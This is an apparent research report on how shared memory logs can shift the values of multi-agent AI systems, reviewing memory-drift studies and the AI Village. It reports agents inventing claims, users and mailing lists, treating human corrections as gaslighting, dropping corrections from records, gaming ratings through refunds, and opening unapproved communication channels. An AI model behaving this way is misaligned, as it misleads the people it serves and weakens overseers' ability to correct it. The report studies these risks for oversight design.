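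NASA had trouble getting people to read its lessons. Its Lessons Learned Information System has been online since the mid-1990s, and NASA required managers to review the lessons throughout a project. According to GAO's *NASA* (2002), a report by the US Congress's auditors, 27% of programme and project managers didn't know the system existed. It held more than 900 lessons, and nobody checked whether the old ones still applied. One official said going through them took about two weeks.

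NASA then improved the search function, but the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012) found that use had barely improved. Of 28 project managers, 16 had used the system and only six called it useful. One manager found nothing useful "but we were able to say that we had checked this box". By then NASA had dropped the explicit requirement to consult the system, so the 2002 survey is better evidence that people can ignore a requirement to read.

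Agents can't easily skip the log, because the operator's software can load it into the context window before the task starts. They may still give it little weight.

### An instruction to look again

*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026), a Tampere University study, measured how much a single instruction to look at the shared memory can matter. Each run had four agents that used the same model. Two of them each had half of a calculation. In one run, the first had to add up the digits of 659838, the second the digits of 861298, and both had to report the product of the two sums. Neither knew the other's number, so neither could work out 39 × 34 = 1,326 alone. The other two had short arithmetic problems that they could solve by themselves.

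All four could save values in a common store, list its contents and read individual entries. The prompt described the store as a place for intermediate results and didn't mention other agents. It also included the instruction "check your workspace again before submitting".

Agents running on GPT-6 Astra read another agent's entry in all 50 runs when the prompt included those words, and in 1 of 50 when it didn't. The number of runs in which both partners submitted the right answer fell from 49 to 1 when the words were removed.

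Every agent with half a calculation looked in the store at its first step, when the store was still empty. The partner's result typically appeared a step later. With the instruction, 99 of 100 agents looked again after their partner had written, and all 99 read the value. Without the instruction, none looked again. Removing it also reduced the number of runs in which at least one partner saved a result from 50 to 28.

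The researchers gave each agent a private store, with the same instructions, to check that the answers had travelled through the shared one. The agents saved their results just as often, but the runs in which both partners were right fell from 49 of 50 to none. The agents could not tell whether their store was private, so the equal rate of saving suggests that they were writing notes for themselves rather than messages for others.

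A second researcher in the group rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol, without access to the original system. For the tests of the instruction and the private store, the two researchers fixed the design in advance, and each committed to a set of results before seeing the other's. The second version again produced the result in 50 of 50 runs with the instruction and 1 of 50 without it. Joint success fell from 47 of 50 to none when the store was private. The evidence is therefore very strong for GPT-6 Astra.

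Removing the instruction had less effect on other models. With GPT-5.4 mini, it cut reading from 33 of 50 runs to 11 in the original version but made no clear difference in the replication, where badly formatted replies had eliminated many runs. Claude Sonnet 5 rarely saved a result, so its partner usually had nothing to find. But when the researchers put the partner's value in the store beforehand, all four models they tested found and used it in nearly every run.

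The agents also readily used what they found. In the main study and its replication, an agent saw someone else's entry in a list of the store's contents in 501 runs, and an agent read such an entry in 493 of them. They could still reject a value they were able to check. In one run, two agents with separate problems saved their answers under the same name, so one read back 77 where it had stored 52. It noted that 77 was wrong and submitted 52. The partners in the joint calculation couldn't check each other's numbers and simply used them.

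If agents had to read the log only at the start of a task, they would miss anything that other agents wrote during it. Suppose a maintenance agent reads the log at 9:00 and restarts a database at 9:30. If another agent warned at 9:05 that an export was running, the maintenance agent would not see the warning before the restart. It would see the warning if it had to reread the log before any irreversible step, but it would also be exposed to entries that nobody had reviewed yet.

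Abrahamsson and colleagues tested tiny groups of agents on arithmetic problems, and the task gave each agent the name of the value it needed. Their result shows that a routine instruction can determine whether one agent's text reaches another. They didn't measure values in the moral sense, so the result doesn't show how reading that text affects an agent's priorities.

### What agents share when nobody tells them to

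Most maintenance tasks don't depend on a number that only one other agent has. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to maintenance work, one that agents could attempt alone but do better with help. Five copies of one model each had to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions. They could test only a limited number of inputs per function, and each was scored only on its own predictions. The prompt mentioned a shared message board but didn't ask the agents to use it.

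In the main comparison, all five agents had the same eight functions but weren't told this, and each agent could test eight inputs per function. GPT-6 Astra agents posted about 35 messages to the board per run, Gemini 4 Argon agents about 29 and GPT-6.1 Sol agents about 28. Four of the 13 models never posted. Only the three most active models improved much with the board. On a scale where a perfect prediction scores 1 and always guessing the average scores 0.5, Argon's score rose from 0.629 without the board to 0.943 with it, while Sol and Astra each gained about 0.11.

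How the agents used the board mattered more than how much they posted. Claude Fable 5.1 agents usually solved the problem alone and then posted a summary. When they could test 16 or more inputs per function, none of their peers read these posts. Sol and Astra agents exchanged data, often late in the run. In one Argon run, an agent asked the others to pause their queries while it found out which inputs mattered. They waited, then ran tests that complemented its own. Agents can thus follow a peer's instruction even when no operator has given that peer authority. In this run, following the instruction helped all of the agents because they wanted the same information.

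Whether agents read messages also depended on need. With four tests per function, 46% of Sol agents read them. The share rose to 80% with 16 tests and fell back to 46% with 32, when some agents judged their own data sufficient. In a run where the agents had no functions in common, one Sol agent reported that its values didn't match a peer's and never posted again.

The researchers then removed the board and left a file in a shared folder from a fictitious "Agent 006" asking for data. Sol and Astra agents responded by exchanging messages through files. Some Fable agents decided that the request was irrelevant or couldn't be trusted. When the folder was empty, no agent tried to communicate. Eichhorn and colleagues also describe a case outside the laboratory, in which agents in OpenAI evaluations in July 2026 turned a shared software cache into a message board that nobody had required them to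 write to or read.

Requiring agents to read the log removes much of this selection. This helps when an agent doesn't know what it is missing. An agent that has never heard of the nightly export, for example, has no reason to search for a warning about it. Kim and colleagues found gains from a shared store when reading was optional, so their results don't show that loading everything would work better. Required reading would also show the agent complaints about slow owners that it would otherwise have no reason to open.

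In Eichhorn and colleagues' experiment, agents mostly shared observations and methods, and nobody had a reason to mislead. Nothing carried over from one run to the next, so the experiment can't show how a habit builds up over months.

### March's model of a group and its code

For longer periods, the best guide is a model of human organisations. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, imagined an organisation whose members learn from a common "code" of accepted beliefs while the code learns from them. A shared log with a duty to write and a duty to read has the same two-way structure. The model works as follows:

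1. Reality consists of 30 facts, each with a value of +1 or −1, chosen at random.
2. Each of 50 members has a belief about every fact: +1, −1 or 0, where 0 means no opinion. These are random at the start. The code begins with 0 for every fact.
3. In each period, if the code has an opinion on a fact and a member's belief differs from it, the member switches to the code's opinion with probability *p*₁. This is the socialisation rate.
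4. The code copies the members who are right about more facts than it is. For each fact, let *k* be the number of these better-informed members who disagree with the code minus the number who agree. If *k* is positive, the code adopts the majority view of this group with probability 1 − (1 − *p*₂)^*k*, where *p*₂ is the code's learning rate.

If *p*₂ is 0.5, the code changes with a probability of 50% when *k* is 1 and 94% when *k* is 4.

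Nobody in the model observes reality directly. Knowledge improves because the code copies well-informed members and everyone else copies the code, but false beliefs spread in the same way. Eventually every member's beliefs match the code, and nothing changes after that, even if some of those beliefs are wrong.

March ran the simulation 80 times for each setting. Faster socialisation brought agreement sooner but left the organisation with less knowledge. Final knowledge was highest when members learned slowly from the code and the code was updated quickly from their beliefs.

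### Why fast learners end up knowing less

Only members who disagree with the code can correct it, and fast socialisation quickly makes them adopt its beliefs. Suppose the code is wrong about one fact and 20 of the 50 members are right. While the code stays wrong, a *p*₁ of 0.9 gives each of the 20 a 10% chance of keeping the correct belief through each period. On average, two still hold it after one period and 0.2 after two. If *p*₁ is 0.1, an average of 18 still hold it after one period and about 12 after five, so they have several periods in which to correct the code.

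Each member still has a good reason to learn quickly from the code, because the code is usually more accurate than the average member. But when all of them do, the whole group suffers later because nobody is left to correct the code's remaining errors.

March also tried mixing fast learners, with *p*₁ at 0.9, and slow learners, with *p*₁ at 0.1. At the same average learning rate, the mixed group ended up with more knowledge than a group in which everyone learned at the same speed. Most of the improvement came from the slow learners, but the fast learners got most of the benefit. Since no one gains by being slow themselves, an operator who wanted some agents to be slow readers would have to assign them that role.

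New members can also preserve disagreement. In another version of the model, each member left with probability *p*₃ per period and was replaced by a newcomer with random beliefs. Newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced. But when socialisation was fast, moderate turnover improved the code, because a few newcomers were right where it was wrong. When socialisation was slow, turnover only made the code less accurate. *Exact solutions of the simplified March model for organizational learning* (2024) describes a possible optimal turnover rate that depends on the learning rates.

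Turnover mattered most when reality changed. March gave each fact a 2% chance of reversing in each period. Without turnover, the code's accuracy rose for a while and then fell to chance level, because the members already agreed and had nothing to learn from one another. With 10% turnover per period, the code stayed moderately accurate.

Starting every session afresh resembles extremely high turnover, except that new sessions of one model start with nearly the same beliefs. March's newcomers had random ones. March warned that turnover works much less well if recruits already resemble the code, and an agent that loads the log before doing anything else resembles the code from its first step.

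Unlike the members in March's model, agents can observe part of reality. If the log contains a false claim that a backup runs hourly, an agent can check the schedule. Checking should correct some factual errors that would survive in the model, but not misjudgements about how long to wait for an owner.

### When the log copies the best performers

March modelled beliefs about facts, but the same rules can describe values with two changes. One of the 30 facts becomes a practice, "ask the owner before deleting data". The log also copies the agents who score best on something the operator measures, such as repair time, rather than the members who know most. Some systems already select advice by results. Zhang and colleagues, for example, counted how often each item of advice had helped.

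Suppose 30 of the 50 maintenance agents ask owners and 20 don't, and the log's advice is to ask. If asking had no effect on the score, perhaps a fifth of each group would score well enough for the log to copy them. That would be six agents that ask and four that don't, so *k* would be 4 − 6 = −2 and the log's advice would stay the same.

But asking takes 20 minutes. Suppose that only 10% of the agents who ask reach the high-scoring group, compared with 35% of those who don't. The group now contains three agents who ask and seven who don't. *k* is 4, and if *p*₂ is 0.5, the advice has a 94% chance of being dropped from the log, even though most of the collective still asks. If "don't ask" replaces it and *p*₁ is 0.9, an average of 27 of the 30 agents who ask will stop in the next period.

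The three agents that still ask are slow, so they rarely score well enough for their entries to be copied into the log. Asking is unlikely to become common again unless agents that skip it score lower. Deleting a backup without asking might lower an agent's score, but only if the score counts lost data and somebody discovers the loss in time.

As with the mistake log, the rule weakens even if every entry is honest, because the score reflects the drawbacks of following it but not the benefits. If the operator could detect every unauthorized deletion and subtract enough points for it, the same selection would preserve the rule.

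A value can also disappear by chance, even if it has no effect on the score. If the log copies only the five best performers, and they are effectively a random sample of the 50 agents, there is a 31% chance that most of them don't ask. Copying more agents makes this less likely. But if asking lowers the score, copying more high scorers doesn't help, because they are still an unrepresentative group.

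The numbers are invented. A curator may well reject an entry that contradicts the charter, and because the agents also load the charter in every session, many of them should be reluctant to follow such an entry. Neither protection applies to a value that the charter doesn't mention.

### One log and many readers

In *Cultural Transmission and Evolution* (1981), Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman examined how the speed of cultural change depends on who people learn from. When parents teach their own children, new habits spread slowly and families can remain different. When one teacher or leader reaches many people at once, a new habit can spread quickly and the group becomes more alike. A log that every agent must read works in the second way, even though many agents write to it.

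Suppose agents could pass on a habit only in person, and each agent with the habit told one other agent per day. Even if everyone accepted it, the habit would take six days to reach all 50 agents, because the number of agents with it can at most double each day. An agent could also refuse it at any of the 49 steps. If a curator instead accepts the habit into the log overnight, all 1,000 of the next day's sessions load it. Each agent can still decline to follow it, but the curator alone decides whether they all see it.

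Corrections spread just as fast. Once the operator deletes a bad entry, the next day's sessions no longer load it, whereas a rumour can keep circulating long after its source withdraws it. But any entries that agents wrote under the influence of the deleted entry remain.

Separate logs could also lead similar groups to develop different practices. Even with the same model and charter, the agents in one group might all come to ask before every deletion, while those in another might all come to ask only when there is time. An operator would need to compare the groups to notice the difference, since the agents within each would generally agree.

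### Agreement between agents that read the same entry

Operators often treat agreement between agents as a safeguard. For example, five agents might review a proposed deletion, with the majority deciding. If each agent is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are wrong is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

or about 0.9%. If all five follow the same log entry and that entry is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 10% of the time too. The operator pays for five reviews but gets the reliability of one. If the entry settles the matter in 30% of cases and the agents judge independently in the rest, the majority is wrong about 3.6% of the time.

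A unanimous vote becomes especially misleading. If the agents' errors were independent, all five would be wrong together once in 100,000 decisions, so an operator could reasonably trust a unanimous vote. If they all follow the same log entry, every vote is unanimous and one in ten is wrong.

Copies of one model already tend to make the same mistakes, so the 0.9% is optimistic even without a log. Contact between agents can make this worse. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) found that groups of interacting agents lost more diversity of opinion than the same agents did working alone. The groups also became more extreme instead of compromising, and in 53 runs every agent that took a position ended up on the same side.

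*Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that agents that worked together overlooked similar security flaws in code. In a hiring task, one biased agent made others biased, and the bias remained after the researchers removed that agent. Neither new random seeds nor a mixture of models noticeably reduced the convergence. An operator therefore can't assume that reviewers from different companies will be independent if they all load the same log.

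These experiments tested interaction between agents without a compulsory log, which would give the agents even more text in common. To get an independent opinion on a deletion, the operator would need at least some reviewers that haven't read the log. The same applies to an agent that monitors the others, because if it reads 40 entries about slow owners before it checks a deletion, it may accept the same excuse as the agent that deleted the backup.

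## What experiments and live systems show about drift through memory

No experiment has tested whether 40 true entries about slow owners would loosen an agent's behaviour. In the closest experiments, researchers give an agent notes from earlier work, then a request it should refuse or handle carefully. They compare its answers with those of the same model without the notes.

### Refusals before and after memory

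In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open-weight model. For three rounds, the agent worked on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and distilled what it had tried into general strategies. The researchers then gave it requests for harmful code from the RedCode-Gen benchmark. The agent refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies in its context and 54.4% with them. The share it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the strategies, it neither refused nor successfully carried out the remaining 25%.

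The strategies came from fixing bugs, and nobody had tampered with them. Advice on finishing code may have led the agent to treat a harmful request as another task to complete. But the baseline agent had no memory, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of adding more coding text to the prompt.

In a second experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases set in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the model a memory of past actions and the feedback on them, then a new query for which the action that had earned good feedback was wrong. In one medical case, the user had been shot, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured them and suggested deep breathing. None of the seven models gave an unsafe answer without the memory. With it, 71.8% of answers were unsafe on average, and GPT-5 had the lowest rate and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest.

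The researchers wrote these one-sided histories to give the shortcut a record of success, whereas a real log would probably contain some failures too. The result shows that models readily copy a rewarded pattern, but the experiment did not measure how often ordinary work would produce such a record.

The researchers also ran a customer-service agent through 100 rounds with simulated users and gave it ten test queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60 and then suddenly became much less safe, so an operator watching for a slow decline would have had no warning. By contrast, safety declined gradually when Shao and colleagues trained models' weights on data the models had generated themselves. Between rounds 50 and 60, the customer-service agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as a way to earn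 high ratings. In the maintenance collective, the equivalent might be one agent that deletes a backup without asking, restores a service in two minutes and logs the customer's thanks.

The 100-round test used one older model, Qwen2.5-72B, and each test query counted for 10 percentage points, so the result is only a rough guide to timing.

Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently helped somewhat. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, which recovered 28% of the earlier drop. In the 40 cases, the average share of unsafe answers fell from 71.8% to 51.4%.

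### The same test with newer models

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, repeated the 40-case test with 11 newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers, with or without memory. The other ten did much worse, and their average rates of unsafe answers were:

| Setting | No memory | With memory | With memory and a cautionary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
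| Sales | 53% | 89% | 59% |
| Customer service | 1% | 98% | 88% |
| Medicine | 0% | 70% | 61% |
| Finance | 1% | 35% | 26% |

Customer service gives the clearest result, because the models behaved almost perfectly without memory and almost always badly with it. The sales figures are harder to interpret because more than half the answers were unsafe before the models had any memory, whereas Shao and colleagues had found no unsafe answers at that stage. Only the 36-point rise could count as drift.

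The two baselines may differ because the models differ or because the judges differ. Shao and colleagues had both a human and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the answers. Liu and colleagues used only Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had given the most unsafe answers in the earlier test. With about ten cases per setting, a single judgement moves a model's score by about 10 points.

Models responded very differently to the cautionary prompt, which the averages don't show. In sales, it cut unsafe answers from 100% to 0% for GPT-5.2 and from 90% to 0% for Gemini 3 Pro, but the rate rose from 80% to 100% for Kimi K2 and Seed-OSS-36B. In customer service, the prompt made no difference to GPT-5.2, which stayed at 100%. An operator who adds such a warning to a log would have to test it on each model and each kind of task.

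### Preferences that carry over into unrelated work

The histories in those tests were about the same kind of work as the new query. Dabas and colleagues tested biased memories that had nothing to do with the task, and these still worsened critical settings at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 for neutral memories. The researchers' benchmark, MEMDRIFT, covers five traits, such as impatience and thrift, in seven professional fields, with three scenarios for each combination, or 105 in all.

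The drift, or excess over neutral memories, ranged from 0.33 to 0.78 across the eight models. The researchers deliberately looked for bad cases. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote each scenario, GPT-5.2 attempted it, and a judge scored the result. Claude then used the score in up to four attempts to produce more drift. People checked that the best version was realistic and that its biased memories were irrelevant to the task. Most of the other models drifted more than GPT-5.2, so the scenarios didn't merely exploit a quirk of the model they were developed on.

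A few biased memories among neutral ones could produce nearly the full effect. If that also holds for a shared log, an operator can't assume that 950 sensible entries will outweigh 50 impatient ones.

Dabas and colleagues also ran the test through three widely used memory systems that automatically selected what to store. The systems often dropped the personal context of a memory and kept the preference as a general instruction. A curator makes a similar change when it turns a complaint about one payroll outage into advice for every job.

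To see whether real software has settings of this kind, the researchers scanned 6,062 tools that agents can use and flagged 608 as vulnerable. They induced drift in 42 of the 50 flagged tools they tested, compared with 3 of 50 unflagged ones. In one example, a code-hosting tool's visibility setting changed from private to public, which exposed code covered by health-privacy law. One of the five traits affected settings that control human approval, which are similar to the rule about asking owners.

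MEMDRIFT is good evidence that irrelevant text in memory can change consequential choices. It is much weaker evidence about how often this happens, and no evidence about whether the effect accumulates, because each memory set stayed fixed throughout the test.

### Whether risk grows as memory grows

Running an agent for months and counting its violations can be a misleading way to study accumulation, as *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) shows. In the study, an email agent worked through 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, the American energy company, written between January 2000 and August 2001. Violations piled up as the company approached collapse, but they also piled up for an agent with no memory, because the emails were becoming more numerous and more sensitive.

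The researchers therefore varied only the agent's memory. They saved copies of it after different numbers of interactions, asked the same questions with each copy, and prevented the agent from storing its answers. They also ran the same model on each question without memory. They attributed a violation to memory only if the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without it was safe, and they could trace the unsafe content to something the agent had retrieved.

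One study tested eight memory designs on office work, and also tested agents like OpenClaw that keep notes in plain files. It used only ordinary memories, whereas Pan and colleagues study entries planted by attackers. In both kinds of agent, the rate of violations caused by memory rose with the amount of memory. Shuffling the order of the interactions made little difference, so their content seems to matter more than their order.

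One office case shows how harmless entries can combine. A summariser read two emails, one giving an employee £15,000 in severance pay and the other giving a colleague £25,000. It stored a general range of £15,000 to £25,000 for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, which nobody had approved.

For the file-based agents, the researchers put unique strings in files that held passwords and similar secrets, and recorded a violation if any of those strings appeared in a reply, a saved file or a log. The added memories described routine work with configurations and services. Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that the growing text drew attention away from safety instructions and made handling secrets look normal. Their explanation resembles Vaughan's account of NASA, except that the routine entries didn't break a rule.

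Of the studies so far, this one has the best design for measuring change over time. Its main figures overstate how common the problem is because they come from questions that had already caused a violation in a pilot run. Randomly chosen questions showed the same upward trend at lower rates. The measure also leaves out cases where memory made an unsafe answer safe. Most of the violations were leaks, outdated facts or unauthorised promises, mistakes an agent could make more often without caring any less about privacy.

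Rath (2026) gives a much more dramatic account in *Agent Drift*. Rath reports that drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions and that drifting systems had a task success rate of 50.6%, compared with 87.3% for stable ones. But these figures come from 847 simulated workflows that modelled the "behavioral characteristics" of GPT-4 and two Claude models, and Rath ran no agents. The 342 cases on which Rath based the classification of drift were also "projected". The results therefore depend on Rath's assumptions about how agents behave.

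The numbers also don't fit together. Rath's stability index started at 0.94 in the control group. It reportedly fell by 0.08 per 50 interactions over the first 100, and by 0.19 per 50 between interactions 300 and 400. If it fell at only the slower rate in between, the total drop by interaction 400 would be

0.16 + 0.32 + 0.38 = 0.86

which would leave the index at 0.08. Yet Rath reports that two of its four components, the steepest faller and the most resilient, lost about 46% and 45% over 500 interactions. The comparison between drifting and stable systems is partly circular as well. The index includes how often humans intervene and how often agents agree, so systems with a low index would tend to show more interventions and conflicts.

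Rath's simulation suggests that explicit long-term memory makes agents more stable. That would favour a shared log, but the simulation is no better evidence for this than for the decline. Lam and colleagues cite it without this caution as support for the claim that biases accumulated in memory shift agents away from their original instructions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports another simulated result, significant divergence after about 1,000 interactions, but calls the figure an order-of-magnitude estimate.

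### The AI Village

The AI Village shows what real agents do with memory over months. AI Digest, which tracks what AI systems can do, gives each agent a computer, internet access and a memory file, and puts all of them in one group chat. Between April and December 2025, 19 models worked on 16 goals, according to Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*

Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, followed the project as an outside observer. After 40 actions, an agent has to decide what to add to its memory file. When the file gets too long, the agent summarises it and starts its next session with the summary. Each agent is thus close to being required to write and read notes, but only its own. Agents share claims with each other through the chat, email and shared documents.

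For the goal of reducing global poverty, Claude Opus 4.1 built an online tool that checks whether someone qualifies for benefits, and the Claude agents emailed charities about it. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that only Heifer International replied, and that it turned down Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 separately. Sonnet told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and that this was "social proof". The claim grew over dozens of emails. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had adopted the tool, and Opus 4.1 eventually wrote that Heifer was "deploying globally".

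Opus 4.1's memory file contained both its own rejection and Sonnet's false claim. The agent loaded both with every prompt and still used the false claim. Kozobarich adds that the supposed validation went into memory as an instruction to include it in all future outreach.

The same agents also exaggerated when they promoted a puzzle game, even though they had no false claim to start from. Most of their messages were accurate at first, but after five to ten emails the agents began inventing users and testimonials. The tendency to exaggerate probably came from the models, while the earlier note supplied the particular false claim. AI Village found no statement of intent to deceive in the agents' reasoning about these emails. Tekofsky describes a wider review of 109,000 summaries of agent reasoning, which found 64 cases where an agent said it would fabricate something and then did. A monitor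 that looks only for intent to deceive would miss most episodes like the one with Heifer.

In an earlier project, four agents were organising a live event when o3, an OpenAI model, invented a mailing list of 93 people. AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event* describes how o3 told a Claude agent to look up the list, and Claude created an empty file with the list's name. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contacts. According to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, o3 also reported digital fingerprints for files that didn't exist. That summary is AI-written and may contain mistakes, but it quotes a message from the organiser correcting another false belief, that responses to the sign-up form had been lost. The organiser thought that one agent had hallucinated this "and then you all recorded it to your memory".

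The agents soon had a file, hours of discussion and several memories that all referred to the invented list, and these served as evidence that it existed. Kozobarich describes what may be the same incident. When humans told the agents that a document they were looking for didn't exist, the agents took the correction as gaslighting. Their records showed only that they had searched for the document. An agent's later history of the Village presented this as a formative moment, in which agents "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements".

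This is the most worrying episode in the Village for someone who runs a shared log. The agents began with a false belief about a document, and the history presented their mistake as justified resistance to authority. Any agent that loaded that history could learn to distrust the people responsible for correcting the record.

Agents can also leave a correction out of their records. In a game where agents had to find saboteurs, a technical fault caused the group to vote out Claude Code. An administrator explained the next day that the fault had been real. The agents acknowledged this but let the vote stand, and one of them recorded that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues". An agent that read only that entry would not learn that the administrator had contradicted it.

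Most of the Village's shared records had little effect because agents didn't go back to them. Kozobarich reports that agents wrote onboarding guides without pointing newcomers to them, and documented lessons that they later had to rediscover. Even when they had a tool for searching the Village's history, agents didn't make that history part of their everyday work. Requiring agents to read the records would have increased the influence of the useful lessons, but also of the story about official pronouncements.

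Shared rules can also become a burden. Kozobarich describes an experiment in which the political scientist Andy Hall had agents write a constitution to guide their policy recommendations. The constitution grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and the agents spent more time debating procedure than making policy, continuing even after they noted the danger themselves.

Tekofsky calls events in the Village existence proofs. They show that agents can behave in these ways, but not how often, or what would have happened without memory. Each model has only one instance with one memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, kept clicking in the wrong place and logged the results as software faults, which led it to blame the software the next time. Tekofsky asks whether a fresh copy would have developed the same habit, which can't be known without running one.

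Observers are also more likely to write about a mailing list that didn't exist than about an uneventful week, and the organisers changed the models, goals and instructions over time. The number of published incidents is therefore weak evidence of whether drift was increasing. But because the chats and memories are public, people can trace a claim from one agent's message into another's memory and then into an email, which they can't do with the controlled studies of memory and safety.

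Newer models have avoided some of the early failures. Tekofsky reports that GPT-5.2 hadn't invented resources as o3 had. Others may be learning to be too suspicious. In *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, a viewer, floomf2653, describes how someone offered in August 2026 to help pay off another agent's loan, and Claude Opus 4.5 called the message "another Pattern 14 social engineering attempt". Judging by the number, Claude was probably matching the offer to a list of past tricks. This could be sensible caution or a sign that old entries had made it distrust strangers in general. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) acknowledges "a lot of uncertainty" about what interactions between agents will look like at scale.

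### Evidence against steady drift

Behaviour doesn't have to keep getting worse as text accumulates. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) had models rewrite a passage over eight turns. Every version had to have exactly three bullet points, a formal tone and 100 to 200 words. Each turn added a request that conflicted with these rules, such as including a personal anecdote. The researchers also had models play customers in simulated shopping and airline conversations.

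At each turn *t*, the study measured how far the model's probabilities for the next piece of text differed from those of GPT-4.1, which stood in for a model that keeps to its goal. This difference, *K*ₜ, went up and down but didn't keep growing. Reminding the models of the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered it by 6% to 12% on average in the customer conversations.

Dongre and colleagues argue that something pulls the models back when they stray. They fitted the line

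*K*ₜ₊₁ − *K*ₜ = *a* + *bK*ₜ

where a negative *b* means that a large difference tends to shrink at the next turn, and the difference settles at −*a*/*b*. Without reminders, their estimates of *b* ranged from −0.96 to −1.43. But a slope near −1 is also what random noise would produce. If each turn's value is independent of the last and has an average of *μ*, the expected change from *K*ₜ is *μ* − *K*ₜ, so *a* = *μ* and *b* = −1, with nothing pulling the model back. The results support the absence of a clear upward trend over a few turns. They are weak evidence for a restoring force.

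The experiments also differ from a shared log. The test models were fairly small, the conversations were short, and nothing carried over between sessions. GPT-4.1 read the same conversation as the model it was compared with, so if the text had pulled both in the same direction, *K*ₜ might not have changed. Dongre and colleagues distinguish the loss of context that they studied from drift in values. A stable level can also be a bad one, as in the earlier example of a biased curator, where the log settled with 80% of its entries loose.

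Liu and colleagues found that, in one case, agents' own edits seemed to make them safer. They let OpenClaw agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, and rewrite their SOUL files, which hold their core instructions. Some models changed these files a lot, but agents whose files started with strict security rules mostly left them alone. The researchers then gave one rewritten file to four models and tested them on 30 web pages with hidden malicious instructions. The number of successful attacks fell from 16 to 10 for Qwen3-32B, from 7 to 4 for DeepSeek-V3.2, and by one for each of the other two models.

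The agents had probably picked up caution from the forum, where 34 of the 100 most popular posts were about safety awareness. Most operators would welcome this change, but the agents made it without anyone's approval. A forum full of complaints about slow approvals might have had the opposite effect. The test was small and covered only attacks by outsiders and only the SOUL files, although agents saved what they had learned in six kinds of place, including logs and program code.

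Claude Sonnet 4.5 had no failures in the 40 cases, which is the best evidence that a model can resist bad notes. Its true failure rate could still be as high as about 7%, but the other ten models did much worse. GPT-5.1 similarly resisted another agent's bad example in *Inherited Goal Drift*.

A model that resists drift in one test may not resist it in another. Liu and colleagues also had agents write small programs, save them and decide whether to reuse them in a sensitive task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reused one unsafely in 10 of 25 cases. The same model could reject a bad precedent in a customer-service history, but it also misread an email, turned Heifer's rejection into an endorsement and passed on the mistake. Liu and colleagues tested only models available by January 2026, and newer ones may do better.

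These results give an operator little reason to expect any particular pattern of drift. Memory-related violations rose with exposure in Al-Tawaha and colleagues' tests, a sudden collapse followed one rewarded refund, and agents on a security-minded forum became harder to attack. What enters an agent's memory probably matters more than how long the agent has been running.

### Which links each study tested

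An entry can change a collective only if an agent writes it, it stays in the log, and other agents read it and act on it. None of the controlled studies in the table follows an entry all the way from one agent's work to another agent's choices.

| Study | Written by agents | Kept over time | Read | Acted on | Spread to other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, coding agent | Yes | Three rounds | Supplied in the prompt | Yes | No |
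| Shao and colleagues, 40 cases | No, researchers wrote them | No | Supplied in the prompt | Yes | No |
| Shao and colleagues, refunds | Yes | 100 rounds | Yes | Yes | No |
| Liu and colleagues, 40 cases | No, researchers designed them | No | Supplied in the prompt | Yes | No |
| Liu and colleagues, Moltbook | Yes | 48 hours | Supplied as instructions | Yes | Only when researchers copied the file |
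| Dabas and colleagues | No, a model generated them | Partly, in three memory systems | Partly, in the same systems | Yes | No |
| Al-Tawaha and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dongre and colleagues | No log | No log | One conversation | Yes | No |
| Rath | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated |
| AI Village | Observed | Observed | Observed, often missing for shared files | Observed | Observed, mostly through chat |

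## Following entries as they survive, change and spread

An operator with a live log can follow an entry further than those studies did, from the task that prompted it to the sessions that loaded its latest version. This requires records that most memory systems don't keep. For example, an operator who reads the entry "asking owners delays urgent work" can't tell from its wording whether the curator deleted another entry about a time when asking saved a backup.

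### What to record from the first day

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents did and why, recommends storing several details with every memory. They include its author, time, source, supporting evidence and update history, and the operation that produced it, such as a summary or a merge. Without them, someone who checks an entry later has only its wording to go on. For a shared log, the list might look like this:

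| Record | For the entry about the delayed repair | What the operator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Author and task | The agent, its model and the full-disk job | See whether a few agents or one kind of job supply most of the lessons |
| Evidence | The session transcript and the owner's reply time | Check the claim |
| Version | Every wording, with its date and the curator responsible | Find the rewrite that dropped a condition |
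| Parent entries | The original note, for any later entry based on it | Restore what a merge lost |
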